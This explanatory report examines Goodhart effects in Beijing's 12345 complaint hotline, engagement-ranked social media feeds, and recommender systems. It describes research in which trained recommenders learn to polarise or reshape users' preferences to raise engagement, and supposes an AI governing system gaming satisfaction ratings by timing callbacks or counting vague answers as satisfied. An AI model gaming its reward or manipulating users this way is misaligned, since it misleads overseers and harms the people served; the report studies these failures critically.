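Satisfaction was a target before the reform too. The Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市2014年度便民服务和应急抢险电话管理考评细则*, the scoring rules for an earlier version of the hotline, set the target at 75%. Staff were to call back about 30% of cases and divide the number of satisfied callers by the number of calls.

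### The official results

Official accounts put the resolution rate at about 53% and the satisfaction rate at about 65% when the reform began. Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) gives 96.7% and 97% for 2024, when the hotline handled 24.195 million requests. In the data that Zhang and colleagues collected, the average office gained 1.57 points a month between February 2019 and December 2020, or about 35 points in all.

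These figures all come from the hotline's own follow-up calls, so they are not independent of one another. The Beijing Municipal Government Services and Data Management Bureau, which is in charge of the hotline, also publishes the annual results, most recently in *北京12345市民服务热线2025年度数据分析报告* (2026). A street office therefore cannot simply invent its own rating, but the city as a whole is evaluating its own performance. The calls also miss residents who never complain and neighbours who dislike what an office did to satisfy a caller. One township official told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues that resolving one person's grievance often brings more complaints from others.

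None of this shows that the 97% is false. Most people whose street light works again are probably satisfied.

### What the scores have improved

Defenders of the system can point to how badly the old one worked. *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response* (Li, Zeng and Liu, 2026) quotes an official who recalled, "We treated the hotline as background noise," and describes a woman who repeatedly reported a blocked storm drain in 2017. For two weeks the township and the urban management bureau each insisted it was the other's job, and they acted only after her complaint spread on social media.

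Under the reform, the first office to receive a case must coordinate the response, and a failure counts against every department involved. Li and colleagues report that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from over 20 days to under five. In 2017, agencies jointly resolved 42% of the complaints that involved more than one of them, and by 2022 they jointly resolved 78%. Li and colleagues had unusual access to the reform, interviewed mainly officials and hotline staff, and used the city's figures, so their account may be more favorable to the reform than one based on interviews with residents.

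Complaints have also alerted the city to problems that a planner might never have thought to measure. In the first half of 2025, Dongcheng district received 2,305 complaints from delivery riders, many of them about parking, finding restaurants or changing batteries. The city marked out parking areas and added battery-swapping cabinets on a busy restaurant street. One rider told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that he used to queue for 20 minutes to change a battery, but could now park, change the battery and collect an order in under five.

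### How offices react to their rank

If officials care about the rankings, a low rank one month should change what they do the next. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 333 local offices, using each office's rank in one month to predict how its score would change in the next. They adjusted for differences such as population, area and spending. The lowest-ranked offices gained about 10 points the following month and the highest-ranked lost about 5. The change switched from gain to loss near 150th place. Rank mattered slightly less in districts that supervised more offices.

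Local officials' explanation fits this pattern. They said they move staff and money to complaints after a bad month, and once they have had a reasonable month, they return to work that does more for their careers, such as attracting investment.

Luck could produce a similar pattern, because an office will probably do better after an unlucky month even if nobody works harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore added each office's deviation from its own average to their model. Rank still predicted the change, but less strongly, so luck is less likely to explain the whole pattern. However, the study had no comparison group of unranked offices, so it cannot show how much of the citywide rise the rankings caused. It also cannot separate better repairs from more persuasive phone calls, because its measure of success is the score.

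### Replies written for superiors

China's online petition system, a different complaint channel, shows how officials can meet their targets without helping anyone. *Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) examines the system in one district of a large city, given the pseudonym T City, using 861 online petitions from 2022 to 2024 and interviews with officials and petitioners. The petition office must answer complaints quickly but cannot force other departments to solve them. Officials therefore often reply to satisfy their superiors rather than the petitioner, which Hu and colleagues call mechanical responsiveness.

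| What the government did | Share of petitions | Public satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the problem | 31.2% | 92.1% |
| Took some action, but might not have solved it | 37.8% | 62.3% |
| Only replied | 31.0% | 31.3% |

The district's annual completion rate for environmental complaints was 91%, but it resolved only 32.4% of those in the sample. When residents asked the district to dismantle chemical plants emitting toxic gases, it replied about a suspended rural housing project.

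Completion was a poor measure of whether the government had helped, but the table shows that the public gave much lower satisfaction ratings when it had not. That supports Beijing's decision to ask callers what happened. The ratings are incomplete, though, because fewer than half of the petitions received one and officials kept sensitive cases, such as relocation disputes, off the public website.

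Pressure from the public can also make officials less helpful. Ms Fang, a new employee at the petition office, dealt with building workers who were owed wages. The employer agreed to pay within ten days, but one worker wanted his money in five and complained about her attitude. Her superiors criticised her over the complaint, and she told Hu and colleagues that she had learned to be "cold and neutral" with petitioners.

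Beijing's hotline may be less prone to empty replies, because its staff ask specifically whether the office solved the problem and its managers have more power over the officials responsible. But those officials are under heavy pressure to please their superiors.

### Where the hotline's score could go wrong

Li and colleagues warn that officials may choose quick fixes that close a case within seven days but leave its cause in place, though they do not give a specific example. The hotline's procedures could cause other distortions.

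Callers may feel pressure to give a good rating. The local office normally receives the caller's surname and phone number, and Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues note that officials can find out more if they want to. The city can withhold these details to prevent retaliation when a caller accuses a local official. Callers with ordinary complaints do not get that protection, and may hesitate to criticise an office they will need again.

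Offices also negotiate with the district to have requests sent elsewhere, and the city keeps refining its categories to prevent this. The 2014 rules left properly returned cases out of an office's on-time completion rate, so returning cases could raise it. An office that received 100 cases, returned 10 and completed 72 of the rest on time would have a rate of 80% rather than 72%, which is fair if the 10 belonged to someone else.

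Disputed cases are harder to handle. Officials complain of "unreasonable requests", which include cases that they consider resolved but the caller does not, and demands that conflict with policy, such as objections to the demolition of illegal buildings. Local offices still have to investigate and report on these requests. Excluding them all would raise the city's score, but it would also leave out some of the residents with the most serious grievances, including migrants whose homes the city had demolished.

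Even the meaning of "resolved" is uncertain. In autumn 2022, complaints about lockdowns and access to medical care flooded the hotline. Li and colleagues say that local offices could not resolve them, but also report a resolution rate of 97% by the end of that year. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the city's statement that the rate rose to 96.7% in 2024. Different dates or definitions might explain both discrepancies.

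A score based on individual cases can also reward temporary repairs over lasting ones. An office that patches the same pothole every month may get 12 satisfied callers a year, while one that rebuilds the road gets one. In July 2026, a People's Daily article similarly criticized hotlines across China, noting that some places assess how well staff handle each case but not whether the same problem becomes rarer.

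### What AI does now, and what it could do

Software already assigns many complaints. Li and colleagues report that in 2019 the software took minutes to send a complaint about an illegal building to a street office and two district bureaus, with the street office in charge. Beijing Municipal Government's *Super Intelligent* (2024) describes AI that transcribes calls, provides text for work orders and suggests answers to operators. In 2024 the city also began testing a robot that calls residents back to ask whether they got a response, whether the problem was resolved and whether they were satisfied.

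Other cities have added DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to their hotlines since early 2025. Soon Kueh's *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability* cites a technology chief in Liaoning who said DeepSeek had cut the time needed to assign a case from ten minutes to a few seconds. But a study of 36 major cities found that 14 offered AI services on their hotline websites, and only five of those services could file a complaint.

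In Beijing, local officials still decide how to handle a complaint such as a blocked drain, and the office that does the work does not collect the satisfaction ratings that determine its rank. If a single AI system chose the remedy, made the follow-up call and learned from the resident's rating, it could discover which callers insist on a repair and which will settle for an apology, so residents who expect little would get less. It could also learn to call an hour after a pothole is patched, before the patch has time to fail.

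The system would also have to interpret vague answers. Suppose 70 out of 100 callers say they are satisfied, 10 say they are not, and 20 say something like "it'll do". Satisfaction is 90% if the system counts the vague answers as satisfied, 87.5% if it leaves them out, and 70% if it counts them as dissatisfied. A system trained to raise the score would tend to learn to count them as satisfied.

A separate organisation could guard against this by calling a random sample of the same residents and inspecting the repairs a few months later. It could also count repeat complaints, though these would also fall if residents gave up calling.

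## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Beijing's hotline staff ask residents whether they are satisfied, but social media companies mostly track what users do instead of asking them. A feed governs in a limited sense because it controls which posts a population sees, and therefore which kinds of speech reach a large audience. It cannot tax anyone, and users can leave it far more easily than they can leave a country. But politicians and publishers need the audience it provides, so they adapt to whatever it promotes.

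### How ranking works

Early feeds showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. A feed ranked by engagement scores each post by predicting how the user will respond to it, then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Typically, the system multiplies the predicted probability of each kind of response by a weight and adds up the results. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

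The example below uses three weights from a points system that Facebook introduced in 2018. The probabilities are invented.

| Post | Like (1 point) | Emoji reaction (5 points) | Comment (30 points) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours of a free clinic | 30% | 1% | 1% | 0.65 |
| Angry accusation against a political party | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1.40 |

The clinic post gets far more responses, but the accusation scores more than twice as high. If a comment were worth less than five points, the clinic post would rank first. A comment thanking the author also adds as many points as one insulting him, and a reader who notes the opening hours and goes to the clinic without responding adds none.

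### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. He said research had found that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to find that time more valuable.

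Facebook also wanted to reverse a decline in engagement, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. The company therefore set out to increase what it called "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

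The change partly worked by the company's measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as predicted, but the fall in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close contacts more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in a Facebook survey that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. The new system heavily rewarded reshares, and Facebook's researchers later wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

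Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One successful BuzzFeed post, about things white people say, drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. If Facebook had counted all of these as significant comments, they would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

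Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to the change too. In an April 2019 report, two of its researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents harshly, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. In those cases the feed affected the policies voters could choose between, as well as what they read.

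This evidence has weaknesses. BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigns, and there was no comparison group of parties unaffected by the change. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported data from the tracking company NewsWhip showing that divisive topics and "angry" reactions were prominent on Facebook, but noted that such content might have risen without the change. Still, Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously, calling the problem "an increasing liability".

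Facebook's feed ranking is a fairly clear case of adversarial Goodhart. A comment may be a reasonable sign that two friends are having a worthwhile conversation, but once Facebook gave comments 30 points in the ranking, publishers and political parties had a reason to provoke them from anyone.

Facebook's staff proposed several fixes. One was to stop boosting posts that the algorithm predicted would draw shares or comments as they passed down a chain of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health information in spring 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it. According to an internal memo, he was open to a test, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares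 on political posts.

The company's spokesman, Andy Stone, responded to the report by saying that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit this. Facebook did not create partisan divisions, but Stone's response does not address the narrower complaint that Facebook's ranking weights changed what parties posted.

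### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives users what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They separately obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

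The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. After reading them, participants felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about that side.

Overall, participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly more (by 0.06), but they valued its political tweets 0.18 less than those in the chronological feed. In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithmic feed had made people spend more time on the platform, so it increased engagement even though people approved less of the political tweets it chose.

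The study compared the two feeds at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also measured people's reactions to individual tweets, and those reactions may not last.

### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a larger test during the 2020 US election. They replaced the algorithmic feeds of some consenting users with chronological ones. According to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. As Milli and colleagues note, the study found no significant effect on affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters) over up to three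 months. Related Meta studies that removed reshares or reduced posts from like-minded sources also found no significant effect on it.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only participants' exposure to hostile political posts on X, formerly Twitter. They used a language model to score political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the experiment.

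In summer 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study, with the first three days as a baseline. A browser extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into others'. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility became 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The warming effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it may be very small. Northeastern University reports similar figures for the version published in *Science* in 2025, and quotes one of the researchers, who stressed that the team had removed nothing from the feed.

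People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but surveys after the experiment showed no lasting difference in emotions. In the 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes. Most differences were in the direction expected if hostility increases engagement, so a larger study might have detected a small effect.

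### Why switching off the algorithm may not undo its effects

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) helps explain why the Meta study found so little. In this field experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter of them had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

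Among people who started with the chronological feed, the algorithm increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative.

| Among users who started on the chronological feed | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Considered criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
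| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

Switching the algorithm off did not produce comparable changes in the other direction, even though that comparison involved more than three times as many people. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. Most participants in the Meta study had probably used algorithmic feeds for years, so the feeds may have been replaced too late to reveal their effects.

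Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose checking a system regularly and switching it off if necessary. This has a similar problem, because switching off a governing system will not automatically reverse any changes it has already made to whom residents trust.

X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news media, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of optimising for engagement from the effects of the company's other choices. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from most users. The conservative shift therefore does not show that engagement ranking favours the right everywhere.

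The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested and measured different things. Milli and colleagues recorded immediate reactions to tweets, while the Meta study measured general attitudes weeks or months later. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, whereas switching to a chronological feed also changes many other things, and some of the effects may cancel out. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions on current issues but none in affective polarisation or partisanship. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift.

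None of these experiments tested whether ranking changes what politicians write, the effect that most worried Facebook's researchers. They changed the feeds of a few thousand volunteers or compared existing posts, so politicians had no reason to write differently. The effects could be larger if a platform changed its ranking weights for everyone.

### Ranking by what users say they want

If engagement is a poor guide to what people value, a platform could rank posts by stated satisfaction. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that participant had rated. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and made readers happier.

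The feed ranked by approval was less hostile than the engagement feed, mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds, and the approval feed showed fewer tweets from that side. Readers' feelings about the two parties did not differ significantly between the feeds. An approval score can therefore improve each person's experience without improving how groups treat one another.

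Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see similar tweets, so many tweets had equal scores. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without an increase in posts from the reader's own side. The simulation had only 20 tweets to choose from, though. A real platform would have many more, perhaps including civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

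### Ranking by approval across divides

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people on different sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 90 of 100 Democrats and 10 of 100 Republicans like one post, while 45 of 100 in each party like another. The first post has more likes in total, 100 to 90. A simple bridging rule that scores each post by its likes from the party that likes it less would rank the second post higher, 45 to 10.

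Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe the largest test so far in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 adults to their usual feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two alternatives ranked posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning higher, and one of these also ranked toxic posts lower. A third showed political posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fourth added posts that challenged political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from a range of credible sources.

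Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, which is roughly how much it grows in the United States in two and a half years, on average. Only two alternatives had a statistically significant effect individually: adding news, and favouring constructive posts while moving toxic ones down. The version closest to the simple bridging rule, based on predicted approval from both parties, had no statistically significant effect individually.

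The effect on daily use was small. Use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could reduce polarisation without losing engagement.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the researchers added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. A platform that ranked by satisfaction might therefore have rejected the added news, even though it was one of the two most effective ways to reduce polarisation. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones did not significantly reduce satisfaction.

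The experiment found no effects on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. It could not change people's phone feeds, where most social media use happens, so a platform that applied the same ranking everywhere might have a larger effect.

### Ranking by democratic values

Another approach is to state the desired values directly. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions (2023)* turns social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into scores a feed can use. Piccardi and colleagues built their experiment on this work, so their results are also evidence that such scores can reduce hostility towards the other party.

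A governing system could misuse these alternatives to engagement ranking. The eight attitudes in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment include social distrust and the biased evaluation of politicised facts. Even if an independent researcher applies these labels fairly, a ruler could apply them to accurate criticism of the government. Bridging has a similar weakness, because whoever runs the feed decides which groups' approval counts.

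Replacing part of the ranking may not be enough if the rest of the system still learns from engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions (2026)* describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 recommendations. During the campaign week, total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15%, because the recommender adapted to the change.

### Court cases about addictive design

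Courts have begun to consider whether companies are responsible for designing products to hold people's attention. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently harmed a child through addictive features of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, now 20, started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed the jury a message in which an Instagram employee wrote, "We're basically pushers", and that they blamed her anxiety and depression on features such as infinite scrolling and algorithmic recommendations.

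Section 230, a US law, usually protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future* explains that it was not a viable defence in this case because the claim concerned how the companies had built their products. The companies were ordered to pay $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Business Standard's editorial *Restricting social harm* says the evidence suggested that people inside the companies knew about compulsive use while engagement remained the "organising principle".

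Meta and Google are appealing. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Another US trial over whether Meta drove social media addiction began in August, with possible damages of up to $1 trillion, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*

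The Los Angeles verdict concerned one person who began using the platforms as a young child, so it cannot show how common such harm is. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found significant effects on well-being when they changed adults' feeds. But those studies measured average effects over weeks or months, and an average can be near zero even if a small number of people are seriously harmed.

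## Recommender systems that can change what users want

A recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, might learn to change users' preferences in ways that make them click more. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly with mathematical models and simulated users. The experiments with social media feeds measured how a ranking affected the people who saw it, but did not test whether a system can learn to change preferences in this way.

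### How the incentive arises

Suppose a user clicks on an average of 0.5 posts a day. If the recommender shows her provocative posts for five days, she clicks on only 0.3 a day during that time. But she develops a taste for them, and from then on she clicks on 0.9 a day.

| Length of time | Clicks if the recommender leaves her alone | Clicks if it changes her |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 2.5 | 1.5 |
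| 7.5 days | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 days | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 days | 15.0 | 24.0 |

If the recommender changes what she wants, it loses one click over the first five days and then gains 0.4 clicks a day, so it makes up the loss in another two and a half days. Leaving her preferences alone therefore scores higher if its developers train it to maximise clicks over five days, while changing them scores higher over ten.

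Let θₜ be the user's preferences on day t and aₜ the post she sees. The reward on day t depends on aₜ and θₜ, and the next day's preferences, θₜ₊₁, depend on them too. The post on day t therefore affects later rewards by changing her preferences. Reinforcement learning can find the sequence of posts with the highest total reward even if the system has no explicit model of anyone's preferences, so it can manipulate users without anyone intending it.

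In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that maximises it makes people's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. They also analyse a simple case with two possible sets of preferences, where the system can reliably cause a change but never undo it. They prove that the incentive always appears over a long enough period if the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it. In the example, these averages are 0.9 and 0.5, and the incentive appears after 7.5 days.

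Shortening the period removes this incentive but leaves others. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that counts only today's clicks has no incentive to avoid such headlines. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods.

Rewarding an AI government for results that appear years later would reduce pandering. But if those rewards still depend on people's approval, the AI could also increase them by using those years to change what people approve of.

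### When short-sighted training fails

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by rewarding a system only for immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, show that this can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A recommender can cause it by changing what its users want, or by changing who its users are, for example by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. (The shift can also be desirable. A good collision alarm changes its own data because drivers crash less.)

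Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when it exists but the training process doesn't respond to it. They built simple tests of which training methods reveal such incentives. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting, but a system that learns only from its immediate reward should still defect every time.

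With ordinary training, the system almost never cooperated. The researchers then used population-based training, in which they trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy still learned only from immediate rewards, yet large populations often cooperated, because the selection step favoured copies whose earlier moves had set them up for better rewards. Even without a population, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three out of five runs.

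A company could make the same mistake without using either method. It might reward each version of its recommender only for today's clicks, but keep whichever version has the most active users at the end of the month. This selects for long-term effects on users, including changes in their preferences.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Seeing an article always made a user more interested in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The simulation assumed that articles change people, but it showed that the choice of training method can amplify the change.

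One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each copy of the system to a different environment at every step, so that it does not benefit from changes it has caused. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in the news recommender.

### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied user tampering, which means manipulating users' opinions through recommendations to increase long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the system could get more reward by changing users' preferences. A system exploits it if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not affect users' preferences.

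In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Its only inputs are which sources it has recommended and which posts the user clicked. Users who see posts from the opposing side become more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a maximum probability of 75%. Research on real social media users has found that seeing opposing views can increase polarisation, and the simulation uses a simplified version of this effect.

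A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the rest. If the recommender showed her 30 left-wing posts, she would click on about 12. Suppose instead that it first showed her eight right-wing posts, and that these raised her click rate on left-wing posts to the 75% limit. It would get 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the 22 left-wing posts that followed, or 17.3 in all.

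Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions, and the second quarter showing mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. For the rest of the session it showed mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist user's preferences did not respond to this treatment, and the recommender showed posts that matched them. The recommender also used the strategy on types of user that were not in its training.

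Every time the training was repeated, it led to polarisation that looked deliberate, although tampering was not necessary for a good score. A simple policy scored about as well by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the most successful source. That policy may also have polarised users a little, because it would have shown them some opposing posts by chance.

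The simulation had five users and three sources, and its designers built in the effect that the system exploited. They also chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. Commercial systems use neural networks, which might miss such a strategy or find a different one. So the result shows that standard training can discover user tampering when tampering increases the reward, but not how often tampering increases the reward on a real platform.

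### Predicting and penalising changes in preferences

A company would want to find such a problem before launching a recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes training a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model infers each user's preferences and learns how they change. It can then simulate users of a new recommender by predicting a choice, adding it to the user's history, and predicting the next one.

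To judge which forecast changes in a user's preferences are bad, Carroll and colleagues compare them with two baselines that they consider fairly safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would develop if she saw randomly chosen items, which they call natural preference shifts. For each baseline, they calculate how much she would have valued the items she actually chose. Engagement is not enough to identify bad changes, because a system that completely replaced someone's preferences would still score well if she stayed engaged.

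The test used simulated users who gradually adopted whatever preferences were convenient to satisfy. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term reward with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

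The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, which measures value by users' current preferences. But by the standards users started with or would have developed naturally, they would have been better off, on average, with no recommendations. Penalising departures from these two baselines mostly solved the problem but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

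These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody could observe in real people. When the researchers used their learned model instead, it still ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the harmful one's score, so an auditor relying on it would have underestimated the problem. In one test, a long-term recommender without the penalty had a combined score of 3.36 across the three columns, but the model estimated 7.17.

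### Evidence from real users

All three papers used simulated users. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The later field experiment on X showed that a feed algorithm can change political opinions, but not that the algorithm had learned to change them because that increased engagement.

*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment showing that recommendations can affect even simple tastes. Subjects used three music recommendation systems of differing accuracy. A cue that they would like or dislike a song changed how they rated songs they already had an opinion about. Dislike cues had more influence when subjects trusted the system. That trust depended on the system's accuracy, formed quickly and lasted. A governing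 system that began by giving accurate and useful advice might therefore be able to influence people more later. The experiment did not involve a system that learned to gain influence this way.

Changes in behaviour can also be mistaken for changes in preferences. The video platform experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* depends on distinguishing what a user wants from what the platform has learned about her. If the platform underestimates her interest in a topic, it rarely shows her anything about it, so she has few chances to correct the mistake. A temporary campaign can supply the missing information. Her viewing then rises even though her tastes have not changed.

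To demonstrate user tampering on a real platform, researchers would have to show that people's preferences had changed and that the system's training had favoured the change. The second is difficult to show because Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering by comparing the system with one trained in an imaginary world where recommendations have no effect on preferences. They also note that experimenting on real users would raise ethical questions.

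### Whose preferences should count

Reinforcement learning normally uses a model called a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, one for each state of mind a person might be in. The system's actions can change the person's state of mind. They call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

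In the main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He values the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so if doing nothing scores zero, the AI's total score becomes positive at the third exposure. No policy is best by the standards of both the original and the changed Bob, because the original Bob would want the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them, while the changed Bob would want it always to show them.

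The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose standard to use.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI can do anything that wins over the final judge |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Blocks later changes of mind, and can still cause harmful ones |
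| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their values, and can still cause harmful changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Permits clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
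| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose it, and it can still lead to unwanted changes |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning roughly follow the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard training of chatbots on human ratings is closer to the final-reward objective, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

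Using initial preferences is less safe than it looks. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, the AI will keep him that way, and will even convert him back if he changes his mind. Retraining it on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more of the same. Serving initial preferences can also move people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life, which he will then hate, and keep him in it.

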